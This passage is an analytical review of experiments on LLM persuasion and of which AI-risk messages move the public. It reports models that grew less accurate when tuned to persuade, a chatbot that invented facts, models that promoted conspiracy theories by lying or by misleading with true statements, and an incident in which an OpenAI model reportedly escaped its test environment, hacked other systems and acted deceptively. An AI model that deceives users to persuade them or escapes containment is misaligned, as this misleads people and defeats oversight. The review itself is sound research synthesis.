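Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims. The model rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and a sample of its verdicts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the later GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts also made the Llama models slightly less accurate. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise the attitude shift to 15.9 points. Each conversation would contain 22 checkable claims, about 30% of them inaccurate. That is six to seven false or dubious claims, compared with roughly one in the average conversation they tested.

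The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, the institute's own account of the study, suggests that a model pushed to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker material.

If so, an operator could ask the chatbot for fewer claims and check them, though this would probably make it somewhat less persuasive. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have more reliable facts to draw on. But an operator who tunes a chatbot on opinion shifts alone has no way of noticing when it starts to run out of reliable facts.

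### AI against expert persuaders

An organisation might hire skilled people instead of building a chatbot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in the four experiments that Clark describes. The 6,923 participants held 18,978 written conversations without knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued about ten British policy questions.

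| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | The issues seven days in advance | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 points |
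| AI | Instructions to supply information | About 13 points |

None of the 275 individual humans did better than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

The AI's advantage depended on volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Samin's visitors complained that his chatbot's replies were too long, but this result suggests that shortening them could make it several points less persuasive. The researchers limited length and speed together, so they can't say how much of the loss comes from shorter replies.

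Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An operator therefore can't rely on visitors to report errors.

In September 2026 the researchers asked participants in the three policy experiments to rate the issues again, and 2,782 did. Five to ten months had passed by then, and ten for the typical participant. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation can evidently have a small effect that lasts most of a year, but a campaign that needs people to care about AI next year should expect only about two points per conversation, or plan to talk to the same people again.

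In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Beforehand, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. It raised the average gift by 21p compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by just under 7p.

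The canvassers had to type and could not paste in prepared answers, so they may do better in person. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

### Signing a petition

A donor who funds a campaign about AI risk probably wants people to do something, such as write to a legislator. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI makes people more likely to sign a petition. Each of 14,779 British adults talked to an AI about either a neutral topic or one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages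 from the organisation behind the petition.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second. Effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation about 8p more from their bonus.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that a chatbot that shifts opinion more also produces more action, even though opinions are much easier to measure and would be a convenient substitute. They compared 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second, and the versions that most increased support for a petition did not gain the most signatures. The correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

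This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because with so few versions to compare, a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed. It also compares versions of a chatbot rather than individual people, so it doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

In the first experiment, telling the AI to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition nearly three times as much as other instructions did, but gained no more signatures than they did. In the second, the same approach was again among the best at changing attitudes but came last of eight at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The most successful approach, which raised signing by 24 points, let the AI combine all the others, including appeals to emotion, appeals to the regret people might feel later, and concrete plans for when and how to act.

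The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore collect thousands of signatures with a chatbot that had convinced almost no sceptics. Samin built his chatbot for people who doubt the danger, so signatures and donations would not be good measures of whether it works on them. Mobilising people who are already worried is easier, and there is better evidence that AI can help with it.

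### Advice that left donations unchanged

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with a larger sum. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. A third first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, a third with another participant, and a third with nobody. On average, they committed £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

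The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only about 140 people, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Compared with no advice, talking to the AI could have lowered donations by as much as about £10, but is unlikely to have raised them by much more than £1.

This is consistent with the Save the Children experiment, because Maier and colleagues asked the AI to advise people, not to raise money. When they asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. In 87% of conversations it also endorsed what the participant was already inclined to do, compared with 47% for the human advisers. So an ordinary assistant that expresses concern about AI when asked won't necessarily argue for that concern in conversation. Unless a campaigner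 instructs it to hold a position, it will probably drift towards the visitor's.

Participants also rated the AI's advice as considerably more convincing than the humans', and the AI itself as more trustworthy, but they didn't give more. This is another reason to doubt the ratings Samin collected.

### From a paid survey to a public campaign

In every experiment so far, participants had agreed to talk and were paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as perhaps the most important limit on their results, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are also the hardest to get people to have voluntarily. Simon likewise argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

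Suppose 1,000 people see one of Samin's long advertisements and 50 click, in line with the 5% rate for those advertisements. If half of those who click hold a proper conversation and each of the 25 shifts by ten points, the average shift among the 1,000 is a quarter of a point, and after a month it is about a tenth of a point. The campaign has barely changed public opinion, though the 25 may matter a great deal if they include a journalist or a legislator's aide.

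The people who start a conversation will also differ from those who took part in the experiments. In the policy experiments, opinion moved most among people who initially disagreed. On a public website, such people are the least likely to start a conversation, or to continue after the first unwelcome reply. The experiments can't establish whether the visitors who do start one will be more curious than the average survey participant, which would help the chatbot persuade them, or will already agree, which would leave it little opinion to change.

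The participants also did not hear opposing arguments. In a real campaign, a person who has talked to a chatbot about the danger of AI may see a technology company's advertisement the next day or mention the conversation to a sceptical colleague.

Long-held opinions are also harder to shift. In the study of voters, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing side moved by up to ten points. About one in 25 American participants said they would change their vote, but nobody checked how they voted. After a month, a third of the American effect remained.

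Most of the figures above come from Britain, and people in other countries may respond differently. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports on an experiment with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in which the control group read information cards instead of talking to Google's Gemini. Gemini changed some people's beliefs and some of their decisions about money, but results in India often differed from those in the other two countries. Results also varied by subject, with Gemini doing best on personal finance and worst on health.

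Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and argues that persuasion in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world. He points out that campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to these models, so we should expect to see the effects by now. This may be partly because the effects are hard to see. An operation that moved one voter in a hundred by a few points would not show up in any poll, and people who run covert operations don't publish their results. But his argument should worry a donor more than a researcher, because a campaign needs to affect more than the few people who talk to its chatbot. One pair of survey experiments estimated that persuading a voter by chatbot costs less than by traditional methods, though Hedrih (2026) notes in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that traditional methods currently scale better.

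### No trial on AI risk itself

No randomised study of an AI arguing for concern about AI risk appears to have been published. A few of the 707 political issues may have touched on AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues report only averages over all of them. The closest comparison may be the petition on nuclear disarmament, which also concerns a catastrophe that most people have never experienced. The effects on signing were fairly consistent across the eight petitions, which is mildly encouraging for a campaign about AI. However, people already know from Hiroshima that a nuclear bomb can destroy a city, whereas a campaign about AI may first have to convince them that the danger is real.

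AI risk may be a harder subject for the method that worked best, which was supplying facts. There are plenty of facts about hospital waiting lists or rents, and there are documented cases of some nearer harms from AI, such as fraud with cloned voices. The argument that AI could cause human extinction relies much more on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, with limited experimental results and surveys of experts who disagree. A chatbot told to use many facts would run out of solid ones early in such a conversation. If AISI's explanation for the loss of accuracy is right, it would then cite weaker ones or invent them, as Samin's chatbot did.

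People may also react differently when an AI is warning them about AI. Participants in the experiments that compared AI with human persuaders did not know they were talking to an AI, whereas visitors to an AI-risk chatbot do. Knowing this might make the warning seem absurd or more credible, and we can't tell which from the experiments on hospitals, elections and charities.

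## Which messages about AI risk move people

A campaign chatbot that starts with human extinction will have very different conversations from one that starts with lost jobs, even if both end by asking visitors to support the same law. Researchers and campaigners have tried both messages, mostly in talks, articles and short statements.

### Arguing for extinction risk

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He presented its argument for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values well because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

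*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions at the start and end of the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%.

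Most people's answers did not change at all. Some 61% of the 89 chose the same range twice, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median is the answer of the middle person, the 45th of 89, so a few people who cross the 60% line can move it by a whole range. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
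|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people and may mean nothing. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also reports that AI experts who read articles on AI safety became at most slightly more concerned, a change that could be due to chance. These arguments will probably work best on people who haven't heard them before.

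The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and even before the talk, its median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The event also had no control group. It probably caused most of the change in estimates, because an hour is too short for the news to have changed many minds. But a second audience that heard a lecture on a topic such as AI and employment could have shown whether the argument about extinction mattered or whether any serious hour-long talk on the dangers of AI would have raised the estimates.

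Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possibility that people felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. They don't discuss Soares's stake in the result. He co-wrote the paper and the book, gave the talk, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of this danger for years.

### Smaller studies of articles and videos

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to each read one of four short texts. One compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't tell the honest candidates from the schemers. Afterwards, 13 of its 25 readers (52%) said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Five of the 25 were Wilson's friends or relatives. He did not ask anyone's opinion beforehand and had no control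 group. The differences between the four texts could be due to chance, so the pilot doesn't show which one a campaigner should use.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about existential risks, tests articles and videos with a stricter measure than asking people how far their views have moved. Before and after, it asks them to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts a person as converted if AI appears only on the second list or ranks higher there than on the first. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes the question, which one of Samin's commenters recommended to him.

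The commenter told Samin that conversion rates were typically between 30% and 65%. The measure comes from *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, by Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory. She tested ten items on 50 people each and found rates from 26% to 64%, with an average of 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

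"Conversion" overstates what this measures. Someone who has just read that AI might end humanity, and is then asked what might end humanity, can write "AI" because it is fresh in her mind, just as she might write "supervolcanoes" after an article about them. Moving AI from third place to second also counts as a conversion, and a person can rank AI first while thinking extinction almost impossible. The Observatory has reported a lower average of 22% for conversions that last, which is more informative because people have had time to forget the article.

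Better evidence comes from two studies with control groups. Johanna, who posted her results under her first name, ran one of them for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She gave 1,200 Americans a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixed one or nothing. The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. She used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles may explain part of the result, and she asks readers to treat her findings with caution.

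Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured it. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones, so this is also a small piece of evidence that AI-written text can raise concern about AI. However, reading five headlines is very different from having a conversation with a chatbot.

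### Starting from nearer harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take the danger of extinction seriously, but they make the fullest argument against leading with it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper led by the Seismic Foundation, they contend that years of prominent warnings have failed to mobilise the public, and they offer three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. People also engage poorly with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

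Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. The controlled experiments are some evidence against the first, since participants who read about catastrophe rated the danger higher on average. But they were taking a survey, so they had less reason to scroll past the text.

Their evidence about the public is stronger. About 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet when people rank the problems facing society, AI comes below war, climate change and unemployment. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout.

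In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they came fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method ranks messages against one another, but it can't show whether any of them changed a mind or led anyone to act. People may choose the message they already agree with. Someone already worried about her job will find a warning about job losses compelling without learning anything from it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a randomised survey from March 2024 in which some people read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026,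 2030 or 2060. Even the early dates did little to worry them, and Professor Anil Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

It is also hard to blame the message for the failure to mobilise people. Warnings about jobs have been in the news for as long as warnings about extinction, and they hadn't produced a mass movement by 2025 either. Awareness of extinction risk has also grown since Trippenbach and colleagues wrote. When the Existential Risk Observatory put its question to samples of 300 Americans, the share who listed AI was 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory calls the measure rough, and its participants come from Prolific, whose users are not typical of the country. But the increase in 2026 is too large to be sampling error. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue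 systems caused it. If so, events may have raised awareness more than any campaign has.

Some critics raise a different objection, that talking about extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. After reading the extinction headlines, their participants still thought immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely than catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also finds the claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has in some cases grown alongside discussion of extinction. So a campaign that talks about extinction probably doesn't hurt campaigns about nearer harms.

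### From present harms to catastrophe

A campaigner can also use both messages in sequence. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

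The script that worked began with complaints people already had about jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. It turned to catastrophe only after that, and finished with proposals for regulation.

In July, the script supported the claim about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the incident in August, people stopped treating the claim as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

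Engagious doesn't name its client or say how many people took part. A focus group usually has about ten people, so if each of the four audiences met once per round, about 40 people heard each script. Between the rounds, the firm also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, argued that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, as could having different participants. Engagious tested only one order of topics, so we don't know whether opening with the incident would have worked as well.

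Still, the result is plausible, because the incident gives people a reason to change their minds. Someone who thinks engineers can always contain an AI system learns of a case where they didn't. But the incident doesn't show that a future system would try to kill anyone.

### Worry, reasons and action

These studies measure different outcomes, and a message can succeed at one and fail at another. An article can leave readers frightened but unable to say why AI would be dangerous, or it can help them fully understand the argument without leading them to act.

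In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks. The readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But the results were inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI, a possibility on which many arguments for extinction depend. The readers may have picked up the articles' mood more than their reasoning, but we can't be sure because the group was small and this part of the study had no control group. The other 718 participants read neutral articles, and it made little or no difference whether these described AI systems as if they were people. Campaigners can therefore avoid saying that a model "thinks" or "wants" without losing much.

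The results so far don't show whether people could explain the case for extinction risk in their own words or name a good objection to it. Kestin and Soares found that their audience became more confident in its estimates, and they take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. Confidence rose most among those who had known little about the subject. But a fluent speaker can make people confident without making them better informed, and it is a little worrying that after one hour newcomers were surer about a question researchers still dispute.

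Worry is also only weakly linked to action. In Johanna's experiment, all three articles raised support for regulation, but they only slightly increased people's intention to read or talk about AI risk. The hopeful article raised support for regulation at least as much as the frightening one, apparently because its readers had more faith that regulation would work. A message that describes only the danger gives readers no reason to believe that. However, the frightening article was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause in AI development.

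Engagious found in its first round that people supported all six of the policies it proposed whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for one of those policies may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI poses a risk of extinction. It probably does need to if it wants people to accept a sacrifice, such as giving up useful AI products for years. Concern about jobs doesn't easily lead to action. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about their work, but they often thought retraining was their own responsibility and rarely saw the issue as political.

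### Is it honest to lead with the most effective harm?

Suppose a campaigner fears extinction most but has read that warnings about jobs persuade more people. She could have her chatbot talk about jobs and never mention extinction.

A campaigner can honestly start with what the listener cares about. People often support a law for several reasons, and if she sincerely believes that AI will put many people out of work, she may say so even if it isn't her main worry. She would be dishonest if she exaggerated the job losses because the exaggeration tested well. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to recommending something like this. They explain that a vivid story, such as one about a teenager's suicide, makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be, and they consider these stories useful "regardless of how common they may be". Even a true story can leave people with a false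 belief about how often such things happen, unless the campaigner says how rare the cases are or that nobody knows.

What she asks people to do also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms, such as chatbot-related suicides, will produce rules that also guard against catastrophe. Safety tests before release and legal liability for companies could well protect teenagers, so a parent who supports these measures gets what he wanted.

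This works much less well for jobs. A bookkeeper who signs a petition for safety testing because she fears for her job has been misled, since a model can pass every test and still replace her. Of the policies in Engagious' script, only more local control over data centres clearly addresses one of the script's opening complaints. None would do much for people worried about losing their jobs.

Engagious's sequence is more open than the jobs-only chatbot, because the audience hears about catastrophe before anyone asks for its support. But the firm says it planned to begin with present concerns and then "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks. Being right about electricity bills is only slight evidence that a speaker is right about extinction, so the audience needs separate reasons to believe the larger claim.

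A chatbot makes some of this easier because it doesn't have to give everyone the same message. It can tell visitors that its operators are mainly worried about extinction, then ask whether they would rather talk about that or about jobs, children or privacy. Some visitors will leave when they read the word "extinction", and nobody has measured how many. But hiding the campaign's main reason is also risky. If a journalist later reports that a site about jobs is run by people who mainly fear extinction, its supporters may suspect it of hiding other things too.

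## Whether the method works better for true claims

On the day Samin announced his chatbot, a reader named Ian Turner asked him whether its success depended on being right, or whether someone could automate persuasion for any belief, such as the belief that vaccines are dangerous.

Samin replied that it did depend on being right. He wrote that the chatbot worked well because nearly all its conversations were about the actual arguments and it made valid ones. But he keeps the prompt private because he fears someone will edit it to argue for false claims.

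These two positions are hard to reconcile. If the chatbot can only persuade people of true things, an anti-vaccine campaigner would gain nothing by editing the prompt, and Samin could safely publish it. He could instead hold that the chatbot works better for true claims but well enough for false ones to do damage. That would be a sensible reason to keep the prompt private, but Samin didn't measure how often the chatbot persuades visitors of either kind of claim.

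His confidence in the arguments doesn't help much either, because a sincere opponent of vaccines would be just as confident. The opponent could write out his underlying reasons, give them to a model, and judge a third of the replies basically perfect because he already accepts the conclusion.

### Symmetric and asymmetric methods

A method of persuasion is symmetric if it works equally well for true and false claims, and asymmetric if it works better for true ones. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander drew this distinction between "weapons" in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Violence is symmetric, since bad people can punch as hard as good ones. Documentaries are also symmetric, since a health institute can make a moving film about a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came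 from asbestos. If a side wins because it happens to have the better film-makers, Alexander calls this winning "by coincidence".

He thought reasoned debate was asymmetric, because the side that is right can find stronger evidence. But he said this held in ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, which might never occur in real life. He didn't advise anyone to give up symmetric methods, since the other side will use them anyway, but he denied that they could be a long-term solution.

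Alexander regretted that people have to debate one conversation at a time. An advocacy chatbot that argues from evidence looks a lot like debate and removes that limit. But one of his minimum conditions for a productive debate is that each side accepts it might be the one to change its mind, which a chatbot can't do if its operator has fixed its conclusion.

In a later essay, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Alexander worried that debate can favour the wrong side when its arguments are easier to understand. He believes, for example, that the United States should pay members of Congress much more, because even slightly better decisions would repay the cost hundreds of times over. That argument takes a while to explain, but the objection that poor families need the money more takes one sentence. Debate on a question like this moves people further from the truth at first, and brings them back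 only if it goes on long enough.

A nine-minute conversation with a chatbot is a short debate. Both sides of the dispute about AI risk have arguments that fit into that time. One side can say that engineers can switch a machine off, and the other that less intelligent animals have not fared well against humans. Each side thinks the other's argument fails on closer study. If Alexander is right, we can't assume that a short conversation brings visitors closer to the truth, even when both sides argue in good faith.

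A reasonable reply to Turner's worry is that a method people can misuse doesn't necessarily work equally well when they do. Anyone can bring a false accusation to court, but a decent court still convicts the guilty more often than the innocent. Someone could build an anti-vaccine chatbot, and researchers can measure how many people it would persuade compared with one that told the truth about vaccines.

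### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The experiments that come closest to answering Turner are about conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports on 2,190 Americans who believed in one. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Most then talked for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which was instructed to talk them out of the belief. The control group talked to the model about a neutral topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

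Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who heard the counterarguments ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview, but it didn't disappear.

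The effect also lasted. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy theories had not risen significantly two months later, whereas in the experiments on British politics less than half of the shift remained after one month. This may be because people who learn that a conspiracy theory is false are unlikely to come across good evidence for it later. If so, true claims would have an advantage that appears only over time.

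The experiments could not test that explanation, because the model always argued for the view that the evidence supports. They show that AI can persuade people of true things, but a method that works equally well for false claims can also do that.

### Arguing people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for it or one that argued against it. The first three experiments had 2,724 participants and used GPT-4o. The first used a version without its usual safeguards. In the first two, the researchers allowed the model to lie, whichever side it argued. In the third, they told it to persuade people using only accurate statements.

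| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard model, lying allowed | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard model, accurate statements only | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them, and the small differences could be due to chance. The theories people named included some about COVID-19 and the drug industry, so to answer Turner's question, someone probably could automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines. They wouldn't need Samin's prompt, since Costello and colleagues managed without it.

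In the first experiment, participants also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the truthful model's, and said the misleading model gave them more new information. So when visitors tell an operator that the chatbot's arguments were strong and informative, this is weak evidence that the arguments were sound.

The researchers found one possible advantage for truth in the first experiment. The model moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. However, participants began at 55 on average, so they had less room to rise than to fall. A 40-point rise from 55 ends at 95, nearly the top of the scale, while a fall of the same size ends at 15. This could explain some of the difference.

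### What an instruction to be accurate changed

Telling the model to use only accurate statements made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and had no clear effect on how well it refuted them. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. In these, it often started to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

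This is the best evidence that an operator can make a chatbot favour the truth, with almost no loss to the side that was right. Other experiments found that chatbots tuned for persuasion became less accurate, but the most persuasive versions in those experiments supplied as many facts as possible, and nobody had told them to be accurate. An operator who believes the evidence supports her side has little reason to leave out an instruction to be accurate.

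It was only a partial remedy, though, because people still moved 4.6 points towards the theories. In all three experiments, belief rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a chatbot can truthfully say that NASA lost the original tapes of the first moon landing without mentioning that recordings of the broadcast survive.

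After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the model had deceived them, and in a second conversation an AI corrected the model's false claims. This reduced belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below.

So people can recover from a misleading chatbot if someone corrects it. But participants were corrected immediately, by an AI that had the whole transcript, and the people running the study admitted the deceit. Members of the public who talk to a misleading chatbot will rarely get any of these. Because ethics required a quick correction, we also don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted. If they fade faster than true ones, the method favors true claims more than the immediate results suggest.

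### Four newer models

In a fourth experiment with 1,272 people, Costello and colleagues used four of the most capable models at the time. They left the models' normal safeguards in place but allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, moved people by 16 to 25 points in whichever direction the researchers chose. Claude and Grok were slightly better at promoting the theories and Gemini was better at refuting them, so true claims had no consistent advantage.

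The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly would not promote the theories. In 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote them, it argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average. OpenAI's training had evidently made it much harder to use for this purpose. But a campaigner who wants to spread a falsehood can use one of the other three models.

The researchers also had participants write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. When the model argued against a theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that proportion rose by about nine points, which could be due to chance. There was no clear change with Gemini. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods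 would damage their reputation.

This could limit how far a false belief spreads from the people a chatbot has persuaded. But people can only go by whether a claim sounds false or disreputable to them, and some true claims do. A visitor who is convinced that AI could cause human extinction may keep that belief to herself for the same reason as a visitor who has come to doubt the moon landing.

### Persuasion without feedback

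Most people have at least heard that the moon landing was real. Truth may have even less of an advantage on questions where they have no such background. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to defend a particular answer, right or wrong.

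In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last question was always one the student felt unsure about, and the model always disagreed with the student's answer. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The students' average confidence in their answers rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

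Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answers. They had chosen questions that people get wrong about half the time, so the false answer often seemed intuitively right. The result might not hold for questions where people's intuitions are usually right. It's hard to say whether the danger of AI is one of those questions, since researchers who have studied it for years have opposite intuitions.

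Students learned to distrust an inaccurate model when they were told the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without it, the accurate model persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

### What being persuaded is evidence for

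Suppose a visitor thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a chatbot then convinces her that it is. How much should the fact that she was convinced, by itself, raise her estimate?

How likely a claim is to be true after a chatbot persuades someone of it depends on how often the chatbot persuades people like her of true claims and how often of false ones. Suppose it argues for 100 claims that she considers equally plausible, of which 20 are true and 80 are false. If it persuades her of 60% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones, she will believe 12 true claims and 40 false ones, so 23% of the claims she has been persuaded of are true. If it still persuades her of 60% of the true claims but only 20% of the false ones, she will believe 12 true claims and 16 false ones, and the share rises to 43%.

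In general, if *p* is her initial estimate, *t* the success rate on true claims and *f* the rate on false ones, her new estimate should be *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). She can use the same reasoning to update her estimate if the chatbot fails to persuade her.

| Success on true claims | Success on false claims | Justified estimate if persuaded | Justified estimate if not persuaded |
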